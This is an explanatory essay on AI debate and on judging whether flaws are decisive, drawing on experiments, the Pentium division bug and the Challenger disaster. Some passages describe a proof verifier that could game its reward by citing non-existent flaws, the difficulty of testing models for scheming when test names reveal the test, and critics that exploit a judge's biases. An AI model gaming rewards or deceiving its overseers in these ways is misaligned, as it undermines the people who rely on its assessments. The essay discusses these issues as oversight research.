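In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published experiments in which people recruited online made 507 judgments, with each person taking part in only one case. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose which statement they believed before reading the debate and again afterwards.

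Of the 2026 experiments, this one is closest in form to a debate over a confirmed flaw, because each debater had to argue for an assigned side. But the debaters always argued about which of two statements was true, not how much something mattered.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it did not make the participants reliable. The debate percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before and 53 after, and 92 coin tosses could quite easily produce 53 heads. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

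The participants were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those in which confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to less than 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them less than it helped people, but that doesn't explain why some models got worse.

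Prior beliefs also affected how the AI judges responded. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Before the debate, 13% of their answers were correct, and afterwards 8% were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from about 4% to 20%. An AI judge convinced that every gap in a proof is serious might likewise become more convinced after hearing a good defence, so it would be worth testing for this before using the judge.

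Several judges can do better than one. Carro and colleagues recombined their human judgments into small groups and counted each group's votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident members more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

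No type of panel was significantly more accurate than the AI judges had been before the debate. Discussion mostly led the minority to give in to the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one 18% of the time. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. But their accuracy before the debate was 61%, so the overall gain was small.

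If several judges rule on a confirmed flaw, these results favour having them decide separately and vote rather than discuss it. If the judges are AIs, using different models would also make sense. But voting cannot correct an error that all the judges share. If every model treats conventional omissions as serious, as GPT-5.5-xhigh did when it verified proofs, the panel will too.

### Checking severity without a debate

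AI critics are also useful in systems without opposing sides. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score proofs as experts do. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0. Choosing between 0.5 and 0 is close to judging whether a flaw is harmless or decisive.

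At first, the verifier's reward depended only on whether its report had the right format and how close its score was to the expert's. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for the wrong reasons, for example by citing flaws that did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws in a report exist and whether they justify the score. The meta-verifier rates each report from 0 to 1, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by this rating, so a correct score earns nothing if the report is rated 0.

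The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. Even if the explanations did improve, the verdicts on severity did not become more accurate. The rating also combines two questions, whether a flaw exists and whether it justifies the score, so it does not show which one the verifier got better at.

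Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing an alleged issue is easier than finding one, and they relied on this difference to label new proofs without experts. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every report that found a problem. If enough reports with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labels, and quality checks showed good agreement with experts.

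The method looks for the most severe assessment that survives checking. The meta-verifier can reject an exaggerated report, but no model has the task of finding a repair. The scoring rules also bar a solution from relying on a published result unless it proves that result, so a defending critic could not repair the proof about circles by citing the theorem that a shortest curve exists.

A developer could add a defending critic at this point. It would receive only the issues that the meta-verifier had confirmed and argue that each one deserves a score of 0.5 instead of 0. This would be a debate over a confirmed flaw, though a model, rather than the judge, would have confirmed it.

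### The experiment nobody has run

An experiment on confirmed flaws would need a collection of works, each with a written claim, one flaw that the judge can confirm, and an expert ruling on whether that flaw is decisive. The annotations in VerifierBench could supply some of the proofs. At least two experts should label each flaw independently, using the same limit on repairs. The experimenter should separately analyse the cases where the experts disagree, because those cases may have no right answer to score the judge against.

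Half of the flaws should be decisive, so that a judge who always gives the same ruling is right only half the time. Some flaws should appear twice, with different claims, like the division by x that is decisive for "x = 5" and harmless for "x is at least 0". A judge who considers only how bad a flaw looks would rule the same way both times and get one case wrong.

The judge would first confirm the flaw, then rule on its significance and state a confidence level before reading any arguments. After that, it would receive one of the following:

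| What the judge reads next | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| No critic, but the same amount of extra time | How much the judge can work out alone |
| One critic, with its side chosen by lot | How easily a one-sided argument misleads the judge |
| One critic that chooses its own side | Whether a single expert opinion is enough |
| Both critics' statements, with no replies | Whether hearing both sides helps |
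| Both critics' statements and replies | Whether the critics need to answer each other |

The condition without a critic is essential because debate can beat consultancy and still do no better than a judge who hears no arguments, as happened with gpt-oss on mathematics. The critic that chooses its own side, as in open consultancy, is a tougher baseline.

The experimenter should report accuracy separately for decisive and harmless flaws, because an overall figure could hide that a judge has merely become harsher after hearing a prosecuting critic. The experimenter should also record which critics supplied a certificate and whether the judge tested it. If judges improve only when there is a certificate, the critics are useful for finding evidence but their arguments add little.

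The experiment would have to be fairly large. If judges were right 60% of the time without a critic and 70% of the time with two, the experimenter would need about 356 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing no critic, one critic and two critics would take nearly 1,070 judgments, about twice as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people in all their experiments. AI judges could supply the judgments cheaply, but the experimenter would still need hundreds of different flaws, because repeated rulings on the same flaw are not independent.

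A test with prompted critics would probably make the procedure look safer than it is, because the DeepMind critic did not stop conceding until training. A second stage should therefore train both critics to win against a fixed judge and then repeat the comparison on new flaws. The reward should not use the expert labels, so that the experimenter can use them to check whether the critics that win more often are also the ones that are right.

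## What if significance depends on what would have happened otherwise?

If a flaw may have changed an outcome, the judge has to ask what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. For the spreadsheet behind *Growth in a Time of Debt*, the critics could find this by re-running the calculation without the error. But if the prosecuting critic argued that the published figure of −0.1% led European governments to cut spending, nobody could observe what those governments would have done if the correct figure had been published.

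### Which counterfactuals can critics test?

Critics can test some counterfactuals. In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that two computers gave different totals for the same long sum. Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that he found the cause by changing one thing at a time: the programming language, the motherboard and finally the processor. The error appeared on three computers with Intel's new Pentium chip and disappeared on one with the older 486.

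Other counterfactuals can only be estimated from similar cases. If a nurse skips a safety check and the patient falls ill, the hospital can look up how often patients fall ill with and without the check. The critics may disagree about which patients are similar enough to compare.

Some events cannot be rerun and have few comparable cases. Suppose a chemical plant explodes, and investigators find that someone had miswired an alarm. The prosecuting critic says a working alarm would have saved the plant. The defending critic says the operators had ignored three other alarms that night and would have ignored this one too. One-off policies and future deployments of a new technology raise the same difficulty.

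A single flaw can raise one question that critics can test and another that they can't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI research agent that tests whether another model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agent names the test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. If researchers rename the file and repeat the test, the critics can see whether the name changed the score. But they can't safely test whether a good score predicts how a much more capable model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm.

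People may also be poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium chip, released in 1993, sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided. It worked out each quotient digit by digit using a lookup table, and some entries that should have been 2 were 0. Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that after a wrong entry produced one wrong digit, the chip could not get back to the right quotient. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, found 16 wrong entries, 11 of which had no effect. A defending critic could easily have won on those 11, so the dispute was about the other five.

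A judge with a spreadsheet could confirm the flaw in seconds. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835. A flawed Pentium gave 4,195,579.

Intel and IBM agreed that the flaw was real but disagreed about whether it mattered. Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every 24 days and stopped shipping computers with the chip. Both companies had a financial interest in the dispute, since Intel would have to pay for replacements and IBM sold a competing processor.

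IBM Research (1994) set out both calculations, and a lay judge could have repeated them. Intel assumed that one division in 9 billion goes wrong and that a user does 1,000 divisions a day. That gives one error every 9 million days, or about 24,600 years, so the published figure of 27,000 is slightly too high. IBM assumed one error in 100 million divisions and 4.2 million divisions a day, which gives one error every 23.8 days.

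The two results differ by a factor of about 380,000. IBM's error rate per division was 90 times Intel's, and its number of divisions per day was 4,200 times Intel's. The judge could also have swapped the assumptions:

| Error rate | 1,000 divisions a day | 4.2 million divisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 24,600 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 274 years | 24 days |

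Even at IBM's error rate, a user doing 1,000 divisions a day would wait 274 years for an error. The judge should therefore have first asked where the 4.2 million came from.

IBM assumed that a spreadsheet recalculates for 15 minutes a day and does nearly 5,000 divisions a second while recalculating, for a total of 4.2 million divisions a day. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published that December, Gwennap objected that a recalculation mostly repeats earlier divisions, because only a few numbers change at a time. The flaw always affects the same pairs of numbers, so a division that came out right once will come out right every time, and only new pairs add to the risk. A lay judge could have asked IBM how many of the 4.2 million divisions were new. If the answer had been 10,000, IBM's own error rate would have implied one error in 27 years.

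The error rate was harder to check. Intel had assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely, but IBM showed that ordinary arithmetic produces some of the risky ones more often. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 displays 3.0 but stores a number slightly different from 3, and numbers just below 3 are among the risky divisors. When IBM added and subtracted ten random prices, the result was a risky divisor about once in 300 to once in 2,000 times, depending on the size of the prices. IBM settled on one in 1,000 and estimated that a risky divisor fails with one numerator in 100,000, giving an overall error rate of one in 100 million.

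But this treats every divisor as though it came from such a calculation. Gwennap pointed out that whole numbers are the most common divisors and cannot trigger the flaw directly, and he thought IBM's rate was probably an extreme upper bound for real-world problems. Some programs could have much higher error rates, though. In Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put the range at one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calls the rate for any given application exceedingly difficult to predict, and Edelman thought evaluating the risk to users might be infeasible.

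The judge could also have asked how large the errors were. In IBM's own made-up example, a contractor's yearly income after tax should have been $43,690.67, but the Pentium gave $43,690.53. Few people would change a decision over 14 cents. According to Gwennap, more than 80% of the errors came after the sixth digit. In some engineering programs, however, later calculations can magnify a tiny error.

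Whether the Pentium flaw matters depends on who is using the chip. Gwennap thought it harmless for most users, but advised engineers doing complex calculations to get a corrected chip and told mathematicians to treat their earlier Pentium results as suspect. PC Week ran its own tests and got a figure of 44 days between errors. *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) presented this as lying between IBM's and Intel's estimates. But PC Week's figure was for people who often divide large numbers, so it doesn't show that Intel was wrong about the average spreadsheet user.

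### What happened to Pentium users

Later evidence mostly supported Intel. Nicely reports that none of roughly a million users had noticed the error in over a year. Nicely's workplace kept two flawed computers available to the public and offered a reward to anyone who could show an error they hadn't contrived, but nobody collected it in five years. This evidence is limited because the chip gave no sign when it made a mistake, and Nicely admits that the users may just have been careless.

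The software company MathWorks came closer to measuring the counterfactual by offering a version of its program MATLAB that warned users when the flaw made a division go wrong. According to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Affair*, a few dozen people requested it, and none reported a warning they had not deliberately provoked. At IBM's rate, 30 people would have seen about 37 warnings in a month. MATLAB users are not typical spreadsheet users, and some may have ignored a warning or not reported it. Still, a judge should have asked for this kind of test, which counts warnings on real work.

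Intel offered to replace any flawed chip on 20 December 1994, eight days after IBM's report, without waiting for such evidence. It set aside $475 million to pay for this. Nicely thought correcting the flaw was worth no more than $100 million. MathWorks co-founder Cleve Moler agrees in the company's account that the chance of an error was extremely small, but adds that "we didn't know that at the beginning".

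### When a debate should not change the judge's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a debate should change the judge's opinion. Odds of 3 to 7 that a flaw is decisive mean a probability of 30%. The rule is:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing this debate if the flaw is decisive, divided by the chance of hearing it if the flaw is harmless. If both critics could argue equally well in either case, the ratio is 1 and the judge should keep their prior, the opinion they held before the debate.

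Suppose 30% of similar flaws have proved decisive. In one debate, the judge can only notice which critic sounds more convincing, while in another the judge can see whether the prosecuting critic produces an input that makes the work fail. The percentages in the second and third rows are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Uninformative debate | Informative debate |
|---|---|---|
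| What the judge looks for | The prosecuting critic sounds more convincing | The prosecuting critic shows a failure that the judge can test |
| Chance of this if the flaw is decisive | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of this if the flaw is harmless | 57% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.05 | 16 |
| Probability of "decisive" if the judge sees it | 31% | 87% |
| Probability of "decisive" if the judge doesn't | 29% | 8% |

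After the uninformative debate, the judge should rule "harmless" whichever critic sounded better, and would be right 70% of the time. Siding with the more convincing critic would lower this to 48%. In the informative debate, a judge who ruled "decisive" only after seeing a failure would be right 90.5% of the time.

Arguments about unobservable counterfactuals tend to be uninformative because critics can only argue from what they know. If everything the critics know about the chemical plant would be equally likely whether or not a working alarm would have saved it, then every argument they could make would also be equally likely either way, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. This would remain true even if more capable critics argued better.

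However, critics may know something useful about a counterfactual that nobody can observe. The plant's logs might show that operators responded to that alarm within a minute on 40 earlier occasions. This would be more likely if a working alarm would have made a difference, so the judge should take it into account. For any argument, the judge can ask whether the critic could have made it just as easily if the opposite were true. Intel and IBM could probably each have published a respectable-looking study whoever was right, so the judge could learn little from the existence of two studies. The objection about repeated divisions was more informative, because IBM could have answered it by showing that most of the divisions were new.

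### Judges with a known bias

An uninformative debate also leaves the judge's biases in place. Suppose the judge is inclined to see danger and starts with a 60% probability that the flaw is decisive, although only 30% of such flaws are. After the uninformative debate, the judge's probability would be 61% or 58%, so the judge would rule "decisive" either way and be wrong 70% of the time. After the informative debate, the probability would be 96% or 24%, and the judge would be right as often as an unbiased one.

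If the people running the debate know about the bias, they can tell the judge how often similar flaws have been decisive. But a one-off event has no such record, and critics can exploit the bias. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards the blind spots of a judge who makes systematic errors. Whether or not the flaw mattered, a prosecuting critic could tell a judge who overrates vivid dangers about a bridge that collapsed because of a wrong division, and a defending critic could keep reminding a judge who takes silence as proof of safety that a million users never complained.

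### Letting one critic overrule some of the judge's answers

In 2025 Irving proposed a way to make debate less vulnerable to systematic human error. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answer to any of them with any other answer. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set.

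If the judge could face 10,000 equally likely questions and the assumed error rate is 1%, Bob can overrule the judge on up to 100 of them. Suppose Alice claims that most of 1,000 spreadsheets give the right result, and the judge has confirmed 950 of them one by one. Bob can reverse 100 of those answers and still lose. But if Alice's whole case is that the plant's operators would have ignored one more alarm, Bob needs to reverse only that one answer.

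The rule protects the judge against wrongly accepting Alice's statement, but not against wrongly rejecting it. If the judge tends to see danger, it would make sense for the prosecuting critic to take Alice's role and defend the statement "this flaw is decisive". If Alice lost, that alone would not show that the flaw was harmless.

A list of every question that Bob wants to overrule would be far too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The organisers ask Cliff whether to overrule each question as it comes up, and reset it each time. They also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it does not overrule too many. Irving concedes that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance.

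It is also unclear which questions the error rate should cover. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but debaters trained to win could lead them to strange questions, almost all of which fall in the other 1%.

A commenter asked how an experiment could measure the error rate when nobody has the correct answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers to some questions. Another option, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise the assumed error rate until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The commenter also worried that the answers relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overrule all of them and Alice could hardly ever win.

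This second objection is especially serious for a debate about a single flaw. The organisers could limit the pool to questions from such debates, but then they would need to know how often people get those questions wrong.

### Juries that share a mistake

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge the debate. This helps if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

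If 11 jurors are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 75% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, no better than one juror. But if a shared bias means that each juror is right only 40% of the time on some questions, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, the majority will be right only 25% of the time. So the modest gains that Carro and colleagues measured for panels of judges may not carry over to questions that most people tend to get wrong.

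Jurors are likely to share a bias about the chemical plant, because they all know that it exploded. The organisers could give some jurors only the evidence from before the explosion and ask what the operators would probably have done if the alarm had sounded. That would remove one shared source of error, though the jurors might share others.

### When the mistake shows up too late

A wrong ruling does less damage if someone will discover it in time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that undiscovered errors are a serious problem when developers use AI agents to research whether the next AI model is safe. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In most fields, later experiments or experience expose errors of judgement. But if an overly optimistic safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model, the harm may come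 before anyone finds the error.

They also expect the errors that remain to be hard to spot, since training on human approval leaves the ones that reviewers miss.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but may all depend on the same assumption about how AI models behave. Suppose the assessors start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper alone would double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is not scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. If the papers are ten versions of one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming is 33%.

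Suppose both critics agree that the assessors wrongly treated the papers as independent. The prosecuting critic says the true figure is near 33%, while the defending critic says the papers overlap only slightly. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing debate methods can't reliably combine evidence with overlapping uncertainties, and that some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgement. The critics could ask for an experiment that doesn't rely on the shared assumption, but its result would still be indirect evidence about how the model would behave in deployment.

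Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on completed research whose results the AI agents have not seen. An experiment on confirmed flaws could likewise use old disputes that later evidence has settled to measure a likelihood ratio. But critics that are informative about old software bugs might be uninformative about a new kind of AI model, because they may have no better evidence about it than the judge does.

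## Can expert judgement that resists explanation be argued before a non-expert?

An experienced engineer may look at a crack in a beam and know it is dangerous without being able to say why. If the engineer is usually right about cracks, this judgement is good evidence. But in a debate the judge learns only what the critics can put into words or demonstrate, so the judge may never get this kind of evidence.

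### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of ability tacit knowledge. He observed, for example, that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* distinguishes what we attend to, such as the face, from the clues we rely on without attending to them. A clue looks different when we examine it in isolation. This makes tacit judgement hard to cross-examine, because a judge who asks "which feature worries you?" is asking the expert to stop looking at the whole pattern.

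In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgements that change with the context, so nobody can reduce it to general rules.

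A debate can bring out the relational kind, since the judge and the opposing critic can both ask questions. An AI critic has no body, but it may have something like the somatic kind if training on thousands of flaws has taught it to rate them well without giving it a rule it could state. Knowing how much a proof can leave out seems to be partly collective knowledge, which may be one reason some AI verifiers object to omissions that specialists accept.

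### Why debate favours the case that is easier to state

Suppose the defending critic has a formula showing that a cracked beam can still carry twice its load. The prosecuting critic has learned from thousands of inspections that cracks like this one spread, but can't say what sets them apart. The judge can follow the formula and will probably accept it, even if the prosecuting critic's hunches are right more often than the formula.

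The prosecuting critic can also have the advantage. A mathematician may be sure from long experience that a gap in a proof is routine to fill, while an opponent can list every missing line.

A judge who needs convincing grounds could miss most decisive flaws. If the prosecuting critic recognises 90% of them but can give convincing grounds for only 40% of those, the judge will catch 36%.

Unexplained judgement is even less useful to the judge when the critics are assigned sides. An engineer's unexplained warning about a beam is evidence because the engineer would probably have said nothing if the beam were safe. But a critic assigned to argue that a flaw is decisive must do so whether or not it is. Its unexplained warning is equally likely in both cases, a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge should ignore it.

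### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal in one of its two booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold.

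Both sides knew about the flaw. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, found that since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, so in July 1985 NASA put a formal constraint on launches, which the booster project's manager then waived six times in a row. The two sides disagreed about whether the flaw mattered at the forecast temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

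The engineers could explain why cold might be dangerous. Each joint had two O-rings, and the first had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold rubber is stiff, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared the problem to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first O-ring moved too slowly, gas could get past it, and by then the second might not be able to seal.

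But the engineers could not say how likely this was. During a conference call that evening, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. "I had no data to quantify it," he later told the Commission, although he knew the cold was "away from goodness". His best evidence came from the launch at 53°F, after which he had seen jet-black grease between the O-rings. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. He later showed Thiokol's managers photographs of both joints, but they were not persuaded.

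Some of this knowledge was probably tacit. Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself, and the difference between the two joints evidently meant more to him than to people looking at photographs. But some of it was relational, and better questions might have brought it out. Two flights that both leaked can't show whether leaks are more common in the cold, so a judge could have asked for the temperature of every earlier flight, including those without leaks.

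The case for launching was easier to state. Tests had shown that an O-ring could still seal with an eighth of an inch cut out of it, far more than had eroded on any flight. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy also cited two tests in which O-rings had worked at 30°F (−1°C), though he later confirmed to the Commission that these tests had not used an actual joint. Numbers like these are easy for a judge to understand but may not settle the question.

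Thiokol at first recommended waiting for warmer weather. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the reasoning but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company came back recommending launch. Lund testified that they had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work.

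The engineers' difficulty in explaining themselves was only one cause of the Challenger launch. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the objection. The launch director testified that they would not have launched if they had known about the 53°F limit. So the engineers' recommendation might have been enough to stop the launch, even without numbers to support it, though this is easier to say after an accident.

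### Most alarms do not become famous

People remember the engineers' warning because it was right, but a year earlier Thiokol's own assessment had been more relaxed. *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, an engineer's first-person account published by the Online Ethics Center, reproduces a chart from the review that followed the January 1985 launch at 53°F. According to the chart, low temperature had made a leak more likely and the next flight could behave the same way, but the condition was "acceptable". By January 1986, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle.

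Most of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail. Five seals did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Allan McDonald, a manager at Thiokol, told the Commission that the data were not totally conclusive but pointed in the wrong direction.

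Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 launches have a fatal flaw, and that engineers feel an alarm they can't quantify before 16 of those 20 and before 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. A 14% chance of losing the crew would be a strong reason to delay the launch, but a judge asked whether the flaw will destroy the shuttle should still answer "probably not". These numbers are invented, and finding the real proportion would require a record of all the alarms that managers overruled without anything going wrong.

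### A novice facing two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no opinions about the subject good enough to use. The novice also usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because it consists largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't assess.

A novice may still be able to assess a hard-to-explain judgement indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speaking quickly and smoothly is a much weaker sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses do it too.

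Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: how many other experts agree with each side, how third parties rate the two experts (including through degrees and other credentials), what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. To illustrate bias, he cites a study of research on cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies.

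Goldman was writing about human experts. If the two critics are copies of one AI model, most of these sources can't help the judge choose between them:

| Source of evidence | What it offers when the critics are copies | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Still useful, especially if the judge can check them | That the critic who argues better is right, wherever checking is impossible |
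| Agreement from others | Little, if the others are also copies | That other models make different mistakes |
| Ratings and credentials | The same for both critics | Whoever rated the model |
| Interests | Equal and opposite, because each critic gains by winning | That training has not made the model better at arguing one side |
| Track record | The same for both, but it shows how reliable the model's own opinion is | Whoever decided which past answers were right |

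Goldman's discussion of agreement applies almost literally to AI copies. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes and are, intellectually, "merely his clones". Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

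Suppose a judge thinks a flaw is equally likely to be decisive or harmless, and asks a model that says "decisive" for 80% of decisive flaws and 20% of harmless ones. If the model says "decisive", the probability rises to 80%. The judge then asks for a second opinion, which is also "decisive":

| Who gives the second opinion | Probability that the flaw is decisive |
|---|---|
| An equally good model that makes its mistakes independently | 94% |
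| A copy that agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 75% when it is wrong | 84% |
| A copy that agrees 95% of the time either way | 80% |

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One exception might be a follower who chose a guru after comparing several gurus' records, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. This exception would not apply to a copy of a model, because the copy has not chosen which model to agree with.

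Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects to the whole list of criteria. Levy agrees that people use them and that they can lead to knowledge, but argues that they only extend trust the novice already has. Judging whether two scientists reached their views independently enough requires knowing how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, which takes expertise. Someone who doubts the experts may also doubt the institutions that gave them their degrees.

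Levy also expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled at debating. This is a serious problem when developers train critics to win, because a judge who can't check the critics' claims may be measuring only their debating skill.

### What happens when experts explain their ratings

Some judgements that seem impossible to explain may be explainable in a longer conversation. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, studied questions with no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as many in ethics. They collected 951 critiques of texts that argue for a position and rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique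 refutes those claims. A critique with high correctness but low centrality is mostly true but attacks claims that hardly matter to the position.

Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength because raters often can't tell which of the two is low. Suppose a critique says a voting system is bad because it violates a criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater may think the critique fails to refute a central claim, and another may think it thoroughly proves a minor point, but the product is low in both cases.

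One of the critiques objects to approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Four raters gave it at least 0.96 for correctness. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34. The raters agreed that the objection was sound and that it did limited damage.

The four raters agreed less about another critique, which attacks a proposal that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. All four gave the critique 1 for centrality and at least 0.75 for correctness, but between 0.2 and 0.7 for strength. They disagreed about how far the proposal already accounted for the objection, and discussion did not settle this. The case is close to a debate over a confirmed flaw, because the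 raters accepted that the objection was relevant and mostly true but disagreed about how much it mattered.

To test agreement more systematically, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only in response to a substantive point, not just because others disagreed.

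Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, with 0 meaning identical. The differences ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. The raters reduced almost all of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique although they held opposite views about its conclusion.

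This somewhat overstates the effect of discussion, because each person's final ratings are part of the final average. Rereading also helped. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her test ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced her difference from 0.123 to 0.077. A judge who rules better after a debate may also have benefited mainly from the extra time.

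The raters could usually explain their large disagreements, most of which came from reading a text differently or expecting a different amount of detail in a critique. But when strength ratings fell between about 0.2 and 0.8, the raters occasionally found no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3. So even experts cannot always explain their judgements of significance to each other, and this happens in the middle of the scale, where a judge would have to draw the line between a harmless flaw and a decisive one.

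GPT-5 was the best model in this 2025 test, but it differed from the final average by 0.169, more than any of the people had before their discussion. When models ranked critiques of the same text, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ranking. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Developers have since released much stronger models.

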